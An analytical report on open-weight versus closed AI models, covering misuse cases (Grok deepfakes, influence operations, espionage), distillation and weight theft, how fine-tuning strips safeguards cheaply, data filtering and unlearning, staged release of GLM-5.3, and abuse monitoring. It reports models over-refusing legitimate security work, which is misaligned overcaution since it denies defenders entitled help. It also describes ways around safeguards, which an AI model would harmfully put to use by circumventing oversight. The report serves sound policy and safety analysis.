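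In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material, warned that offenders could download everything they needed to make such material and then work offline. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its count doesn't separate videos made with downloadable models from those made with closed services, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from open weights.

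Closed services can cause the same harm on a huge scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the closed AI service from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI had chosen weak safeguards. It restricted the feature after several governments protested. xAI could do this because every request went through its servers, but nobody can restrict the 35,000 models on other people's computers in this way.

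### What defenders gain

Open-weight models also help people who protect computers, particularly those without access to closed developers' restricted programmes. In the clearest case, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in involving OpenAI's models in July 2026 when the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Investigators have to examine hostile code, which a filter can misclassify as an attack.

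Confidentiality is another reason, because a company may be unable to send its source code, logs or vulnerability reports to an outside host. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes local models as useful for reviewing code and sorting vulnerabilities in these cases, provided the company supervises the model and controls access to it. Z.ai also offered to scan the public code of open-source projects, whose volunteers often have no security budget, with a GLM model.

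Some of these benefits don't depend on publishing the weights. Z.ai had found and announced its 2,436 vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and it could have kept scanning other people's software without publishing them. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's selected partners found with Mythos Preview didn't require open weights either. Open weights also help defenders whom no programme would have admitted, or who can't share their data. Hugging Face is in the first group, and many smaller organisations probably are too.

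Defenders can also learn from the tests. Japan's institute proposes that companies check which of their products contain the flaws that a model has exploited, and consider this when deciding what to repair first. It has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. A large company could start immediately, but a small one first needs a list of the software it uses and someone with the time to update it.

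### How much does closing the weights delay the spread?

According to a commentary on Lawfare, an American national security site, everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their systems. This may well be right in the long run. But securing systems takes time, and a lag of several months provides some, so a government could reasonably want to restrict dangerous models while it secures its systems.

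Other developers can reach the same ability through their own research. They can also use distillation to learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. Distillation means collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and fine-tuning another model to produce similar ones. AI Singapore did this openly with Nvidia's models. Closed developers usually forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competitor.

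On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

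Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few answers to them would have been available to copy. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot spent less effort on training K3 to hack.

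If the filters do keep hacking skill out of distilled models, they protect more than the closed service. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 similarly stated that models from secret distillation campaigns don't reproduce the full performance of the original. But *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly a distilled copy of Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting security holes that the testers had already discovered, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. This was one private test, but it shows that a distilled model can surpass its source.

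GLM-5.3 also suggests that a model can become good at hacking without distillation. Z.ai attributes its skill to practice on hacking tasks, where a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed and doesn't need another model's answers. Stopping distillation would probably slow Chinese developers down, particularly in general abilities, but it would not have prevented this kind of training.

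Someone can also steal the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders and one of those outsiders passed it on, so no sophisticated break-in was needed.

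A model that stays on the developer's own servers is harder to steal, but its size alone offers little protection. A 1.51-terabyte file, the size of GLM-5.2, takes less than three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which would stretch a theft over weeks and give them a better chance of noticing it.

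Stolen weights have the same dangers as published ones, since the developer can't filter or log their use. But they bring fewer benefits, because a government or criminal group that steals a model can keep it secret, which prevents defenders from using the model or testing what it can do.

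## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights, published or stolen, can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. In July, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with cleverly worded requests than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

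Most people who want an unrestricted model can use one that someone else has already modified. Casper and colleagues, in their March 2026 review of open problems, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

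Trained refusals also fail without any tampering. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. If the tries are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, and 50 tries have a 97% chance of at least one success. A closed host may ban the account long before the fiftieth try, but nobody monitors the tries when attackers run the model on their own computers.

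A developer that wants protection to last has to do more before releasing the weights. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to make the model hard to retrain, or check that even a version with all its safeguards removed would do little harm.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that has been trained to refuse a request still contains the knowledge needed to answer it. With data filtering, the developer removes documents on subjects such as biological weapons before training starts, so that someone who later strips out the refusals can get little information on those subjects from the model.

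O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material about biological threats. To save computation, they first searched for documents containing terms from a list of suspicious ones, then ran a classifier only on those documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

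The researchers used proxy questions to measure what the models knew about dangerous biology, and ordinary tests for everything else. Then they attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.) The filtered models showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of existing methods applied after training, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

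Ten thousand steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. By a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in training is about six times the parameters times the tokens:

*6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹*

An accelerator that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in under nine hours. At a rental price of 3 dollars an hour, that would cost about 26 dollars. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, also say that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. The text may be harder to get, since 300 million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 books, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether collecting suitable material would delay an attacker much.

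Filters also make mistakes, and these add up over this much text. As an invented example, suppose that one in every 1,000 of a billion documents is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It would leave 10,000 dangerous documents in the data and remove about 50 million harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed many harmless documents. Larger models may need even stricter filters because they can learn more from fewer examples, but nobody knows whether they do. A developer may discover that a filter was too weak only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to restart training to fix it.

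Later evidence supports filtering training data only for some subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can create a durable safeguard, but removing offensive language or a narrow scientific topic does not. They also cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers often don't disclose how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why filtering failed in gpt-oss but worked in *Deep Ignorance*. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still called filtering one of the most durable defences. The 2025 *Deep Ignorance* result has therefore held up fairly well, but O'Brien and colleagues obtained it with models that had less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's parameters.

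Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to repair it. GLM-5.3 also gained its hacking skill from practice tasks after the main training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. Removing documents from the original training data would probably not have prevented this. Z.ai could have left out the practice tasks, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders.

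### How filtered knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues also gave a filtered model documents containing the answers, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, and it then answered questions about biological threats effectively. Filtering removes facts, but the model can still use them when they appear in the user's message. A tax office relies on the same ability when it uses retrieval to give a model this year's rules.

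The host of a closed service can block a search or notice what a document is about, but someone who runs the model at home can connect it to any search program or folder of papers without anyone seeing.

Filtering still leaves more of the work to the user. A beginner in microbiology may not know which paper to look for, or recognise it when it turns up, and a filtered model may also fail to identify it. Experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. If it is true, filtering would hinder amateurs even when they can search the whole internet; otherwise, it would protect mainly against people who can't find or supply the documents.

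O'Brien and colleagues found that some existing methods stopped a model from using supplied documents, as long as nobody tampered with the model. Casper and colleagues list developing a defence that survives tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning trains the model to lose or suppress it. Some forms of tamper-resistant training also rehearse the attack. The developer makes a copy of the model, trains the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds of this, the original should be hard to corrupt. In simplified form, training tries to minimise:

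*errors on ordinary tasks + λ × harmful ability after a simulated attack*

The number λ sets how much priority the developer gives to resistance. Setting it too low leaves the protection weak, while setting it too high makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

Researchers measure resistance by counting how many steps of hostile training it takes to restore the harmful ability. People who invent a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Defences that survived several rounds of retraining tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

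One likely reason for the gap is that each defence is trained against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Small changes in the attacker's training settings can also affect whether an attack succeeds, so a developer that fails to break a defence with one setting has learned little about how well it will hold.

Unlearning has been especially easy to reverse. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could do it. Tse and colleagues cite work that broke leading methods with as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning. This is the best argument for filtering training data, since an attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of recovering knowledge it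 still contains.

Researchers have also tried teaching the model false information about hazardous procedures, so that a version stripped of its safeguards would mislead its user. Casper and colleagues report that these false beliefs don't carry over reliably to new situations and can disrupt the model's other knowledge. Tse and colleagues describe a more promising approach, which trains selected abilities into separate modules that the developer can leave out of the public release. If this worked on a large model, Z.ai could have kept the hacking module on its own servers and published the rest, but so far researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

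### Testing the worst version someone could build

Since no trained safeguard is reliable, a developer can assume that all of them will be removed and test what the model can do without them. Wallace and colleagues did this with the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters. For biology, they rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats and let it use a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

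OpenAI's case for release did not depend on the safeguards surviving, because the altered model was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what people could already download. Including a browser in the test was sensible because it showed what the model could do with knowledge it had to look up.

But the "worst version" was the worst that one team managed with the methods of summer 2025. OpenAI is better at training models than almost any criminal, so its test was probably a hard one. Attackers, though, have years to work on a published model, and they can use every later improvement in training methods and tools. Casper and colleagues note that a few training examples and longer reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised abilities. Even without any retraining, three settings caused Japan's AI Safety Institute to initially underestimate GLM-5.3 by a factor of more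 than ten.

The result also can't be applied to bigger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards, widens as models grow. GLM-5.3 has more than six times as many parameters as the model OpenAI tested.

Research published in 2026 has mostly endorsed worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. Developers were slow to adopt it, and in March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one example, gpt-oss. They worry that without common standards, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in a weak evaluation.

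### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said that the weights would follow in about two weeks. In a post that traeai reproduces, the company wrote that it was taking "a staged approach to release" because the model's skills create "clear dual-use risks". Selected security partners had access first, then subscribers and API customers. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to noze, which inspected the release on Hugging Face on 2 September. The staged period therefore lasted 11 days.

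Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying open weights. (Concordia later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a distant observer.) They also list the protections that Z.ai said it had added. Only the trained refusals came with the weights:

| Protection | On Z.ai's own service | In a downloaded copy |
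|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse malicious tasks | Yes | Yes, until someone removes it |
| Screening of risky requests | Yes | Only if the new host adds it |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Yes | Only if the new host adds it |
| Most sensitive hacking functions for verified users only | Announced by Z.ai | Z.ai can't enforce it |

noze describes the published weights, the licence, the model card and a second copy of the model in another number format, and mentions no safety filter. Z.ai may have offered one elsewhere, but users could have left it out in any case. According to Axios, Z.ai itself acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release.

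The refusals in GLM-5.3's weights seem patchy. Some early users complained that it refused more than GLM-5.2 did, yet it refused none of the attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

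By 2 September, a little over a week after publication, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. One set of compressed versions made by outsiders had another 74,544. Some people may have downloaded the models more than once, but trying to recall them would already have been hopeless.

Eleven days is enough time to find and fix some bad behaviour in the model, but very little time for the rest of the world to repair its software. The selected defenders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview had months. The delay was still useful because Z.ai could have cancelled the release at any point if a partner had found something alarming.

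Some technical schemes would allow a longer middle stage. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if those layers are small. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

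### What a pre-release test would have to show

A developer can offer a more dangerous model through a closed service than through an open release at the same level of risk, because the service's filters block some of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that society can tolerate 10 serious incidents a year from a model, and that a closed host's safeguards prevent 90% of the incidents that would otherwise occur. The host could then offer a model that would cause 100 incidents a year without safeguards. If the same model were released openly and people stripped its safeguards, it would cause all 100, ten times the limit. Tse and colleagues make the same point when they recommend lower capability thresholds for open weights.

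The limit should therefore apply to the altered model. In Tse and colleagues' scheme, a developer may proceed to full open-weight release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the versions others may make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. Riskier models get a restricted or staged release, and a developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line.

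To show that a model meets this standard, testers need its weights and enough skill and computing power to attack it as a well-resourced attacker would. They should try many kinds of alteration, since compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken safeguards. They should give the altered model search tools and relevant documents, or filtering will look more effective than it is. They should also report how much money, computing power and data each attack took, so that readers can judge who could carry it out. The number of steps a safeguard survived is not enough to judge this, since 10,000 steps may cost 26 dollars.

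The results then become part of the estimate of marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Testing GLM-5.2 would therefore not have replaced testing GLM-5.3, even though both have the same base model.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't report what those evaluations found, or whether anyone tested a version with the refusals removed. The argument used to justify releasing gpt-oss would have been hard to make for GLM-5.3's hacking skills, because CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai could still have argued that defenders would gain more than attackers, or that the added harm would be tolerable.

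The framework appeared in November, so Z.ai didn't have the finished text in August. It allows a staged release for models in the middle category but doesn't specify what the developer must establish before the final stage. Publishing the weights exposes the world to every altered version of the model, even if the release is staged, so the final stage should meet the standard for full release. An 11-day wait is not evidence that GLM-5.3 met that standard.

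## What does central abuse monitoring catch, miss and cost?

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, it could no longer see what most users did with the model. The host of a closed model can see how it is used, because every request reaches the host's servers and is linked to an account.

### From a request to a ban

A host can screen customers before they send their first request. It can refuse customers from certain countries, or ask for proof of identity before giving access to its most dangerous models. OpenAI, for example, doesn't allow access from Russia or North Korea.

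Software screens what users send and what the model answers. The simplest method compares uploaded images with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Anthropic uses this method, along with classifiers, to find child sexual abuse material on its own services, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A host can block a flagged request immediately, or let it through and keep a record for review.

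A single request is rarely enough to prove abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be part of a crime or of ordinary work. Analysts therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. In one case, someone had opened a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

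Human investigators then compare what users wrote with what appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a batch of comments generated from a single prompt was found on three Telegram channels. Leads also come from outside the company, and one investigation in the report began with a tip from Meta.

If the investigators confirm abuse, the host bans the accounts and may warn others. OpenAI shares technical clues that other companies can search for in their own records. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports.

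Anthropic also banned 1.45 million accounts in those six months, or almost 8,000 a day. At that rate, few of the bans can have followed a long human investigation. Anthropic can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, including its limits on which countries it serves, so the figure isn't a count of criminals.

### Why most alarms are false

Abuse is hard to find, even with a good filter, because it is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

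| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of alarms that are right is:

*95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%*

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. A person spending five minutes on each of the roughly 10,000 alarms would need about 840 hours to review them. For half of the alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

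Looking at accounts instead of single requests helps a great deal. Suppose the 100 malicious requests come from 5 accounts that send 20 each, the harmless ones from a million accounts that send 10 each, and the host investigates any account with at least three alarms. If the filter's mistakes are independent, an innocent account has about a 1 in 8 million chance of reaching three. The host would almost certainly find all five malicious accounts, and probably no innocent ones.

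But in practice, the filter's mistakes cluster on people whose honest work looks suspicious. If 1,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security researchers, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their requests, about 70 of them would reach three alarms. With the five criminals, that makes 75 accounts, which an investigator can review by hand in a few days. A host that banned all 75 automatically would punish 14 honest researchers for every criminal.

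### A Russian research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns whose accounts the company had banned.

The first operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The centre hired local people, who wrote much of its published research and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Most often, they used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian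 ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Some of the fakes spread widely. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

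The Iranian campaign offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Mina (2026) traces one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", to a small Florida newspaper, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. The campaign also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention.

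OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5, its first at that level, and the Iranian one a 4. A high rating means that the campaign reached the public before anyone stopped it, though it also makes the discovery look more important. The Iranian articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

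OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. The bans didn't close the research centre or remove the articles. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The operators lost help with editing and writing, which they can replace. Exposure probably hurt them more, since an editor who receives a column from Hoskins can now look up the name.

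### Spies and stolen mail

A second case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic links one group to Midnight Blizzard, security companies' name for a Russian espionage group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

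Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, changed its safeguards in response, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. By then the spies had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data, which a ban could not recover.

The same report describes a case in which account checks failed. Criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking who opened an account is of little use against this kind of theft, because the account belongs to a genuine customer.

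Anthropic found none of this hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger filters. The filters may have prevented it, or Anthropic may have failed to detect it.

### Companies that report their own successes

OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of the abuse that was, because the networks it missed don't appear in its reports. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

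Companies also have commercial reasons to look vigilant. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report, as the American broadcaster WDBO notes. But admitting that spies used a product for months is embarrassing, so companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their worst cases.

Even the host often doesn't know the scale of a crime. In one romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers who report to a boss may exaggerate. Some cases have outside evidence. The FBI publicly warned about another scam in the same report, in which fake law firms offered to recover money victims had already lost to fraud.

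Statistics from these investigations cover only the people who got caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's analysis, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, cites Anthropic's finding that 67.3% of 832 banned accounts had used AI to write malicious software. The firm cautions that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

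Staged misuse would give a better measure. If independent testers ran 50 harmless imitations of known campaigns with the company's permission, and the monitoring team found 30, outsiders would have a rough detection rate of 60% for campaigns of that kind.

### Where do refused and banned users go?

The best evidence that users carry on elsewhere comes from China. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and found matching hashtags and memes online that its models didn't appear to have made.

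The person's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own machines. This shows that a refusal by one closed service didn't stop a well-funded organisation. It is unclear whether the refusal drove anyone to an open model, because the operators may already have been using DeepSeek and Qwen, and people could have written the Takaichi material by hand.

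Users also move between closed services, or use several at once. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that turned out to involve the same actor as one OpenAI had banned in 2024. A Russian operation that OpenAI had already banned returned to ChatGPT and wrote video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that they did.

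Nobody has measured how often this happens, and people who move to a private machine are the hardest to count. In the Chinese case, OpenAI learned of the local models only because someone returned to ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

Bans still have some value even if many users switch to another model. Switching takes time, the replacement may be worse, and careless criminals may not bother. One user in the Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Monitoring is much more likely to catch a user like that than to catch a trained spy.

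### Everyone's conversations, kept for a few

A host has to keep records to find patterns that span weeks. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. If the 10 million requests in the invented example arrived every day, a 30-day log would hold 300 million requests, 3,000 of them malicious. The other 99.999% would be ordinary people's requests, including private material such as medical questions, contracts and love letters.

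The threat reports give an idea of how much investigators can read. In the Russian case, they saw discussions of wages, hiring and dismissals. In the Cambodian case, they saw a status report that identified individual victims, so a log of criminals' requests can also contain private facts about the people they harmed. The same access that lets investigators read a fraudster's accounts, which few readers will mind, would also let them read a law firm's.

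Retained data can also reach governments and hackers. Anthropic answers governments' legal requests, which can cover the content of conversations, and anyone who broke into the logs would have that content too. Shorter retention reduces both risks, but then an investigator who discovers an abuse campaign in its third month can't see how it began.

### When the filter blocks the defender

In 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tested whether models would refuse offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

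Claude's refusal is useful if the person asking is a criminal, but a hospital's security team checking its own defences would get the same refusal. The result doesn't show how often Claude refuses harmless requests, because the test consisted of sensitive tasks. The safeguards also stopped an independent group from measuring what the model could do, so any comparison of GLM-5.2's hacking with Claude's has to rely on other tests.

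The "none" for GLM-5.2 also depends on SaferAI's choice of tasks. NIST reached a milder conclusion about biology, that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions than those of American models. It agreed with SaferAI on hacking, finding that the safeguards allow help with developing exploits.

Hugging Face ran into the same problem when it investigated its July break-in and had to turn to GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Papadatos is right that hospitals adapt slowly, but a filter so strict that they can't get help from a model will slow them further.

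Strict filters also fail. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Universal jailbreaks are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards on many subjects.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

A host can reduce wrongful blocking by trusting some customers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this by requiring organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, but someone who maintains a widely used program alone may have no organisation to register.

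Privacy is also unequal, since only customers with OpenAI's approval can keep their content out of its abuse logs. Blocking a whole country shuts out its students and journalists, and it didn't stop the Russian operators from gaining access.

People can appeal if a host bans them by mistake. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of all bans. These percentages don't measure how often bans are mistaken, because many innocent people may never have appealed, and anyone who does appeal has to persuade the company that banned them.

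### Grok, and a host that didn't step in

In late 2025, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about three every second. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). An AI classifier marked 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

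The CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had invented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also advises some caution about the AI classification. The estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A separate, more conservative count by the New York Times (2026) still found that, of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million probably showed women in a sexualised way.

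Grok was posting the sexualised images publicly on X, which had the same owner, so noticing the abuse required no private logs or sophisticated analysis. Elon Musk reposted some early images, including one of Bill Gates in a bikini, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. X first responded by warning that users who made illegal content would face consequences.

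On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) notes that restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that by then Indonesia and Malaysia had taken action against Grok, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

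In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform despite the restrictions. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described the European Commission's own investigation as a critical test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

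The company that hosts a closed service can stop abuse, but it may not want to. A closed service also gives regulators one company to investigate and fine.

### What cloud hosts can see, and what nobody sees

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for others may still be able to monitor its use. How much the company can see depends on the service it sells.

| Where the model runs | Who can normally read the requests | What else a company can see |
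|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer or licensed host | Accounts, payments and patterns across its customers |
| Open-weight model, sold as a service | The cloud host | The same, for its own customers only |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The customer | Account, payment, hardware use and amount of traffic |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | The user | Nothing, apart from a possible record of the download |

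A cloud company that sells access to GLM-5.2 can run the whole monitoring process, from account checks to bans. It can also get tools cheaply. For example, Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But GLM-5.2's MIT licence doesn't require a host to screen anything, and a small host may not have the staff to investigate alarms. Each host also sees only its own customers. A user banned by one can rent the same model from another, which won't know about the ban unless the first host warns it.

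A company that rents out bare servers sees much less. It can tell that a customer is keeping eight accelerators busy, but a hospital translating patient letters and a gang writing malicious software may look the same to it. If criminals have hijacked the server, as in the attacks that Japan's AI Safety Institute mentioned, even the account is in the victim's name.

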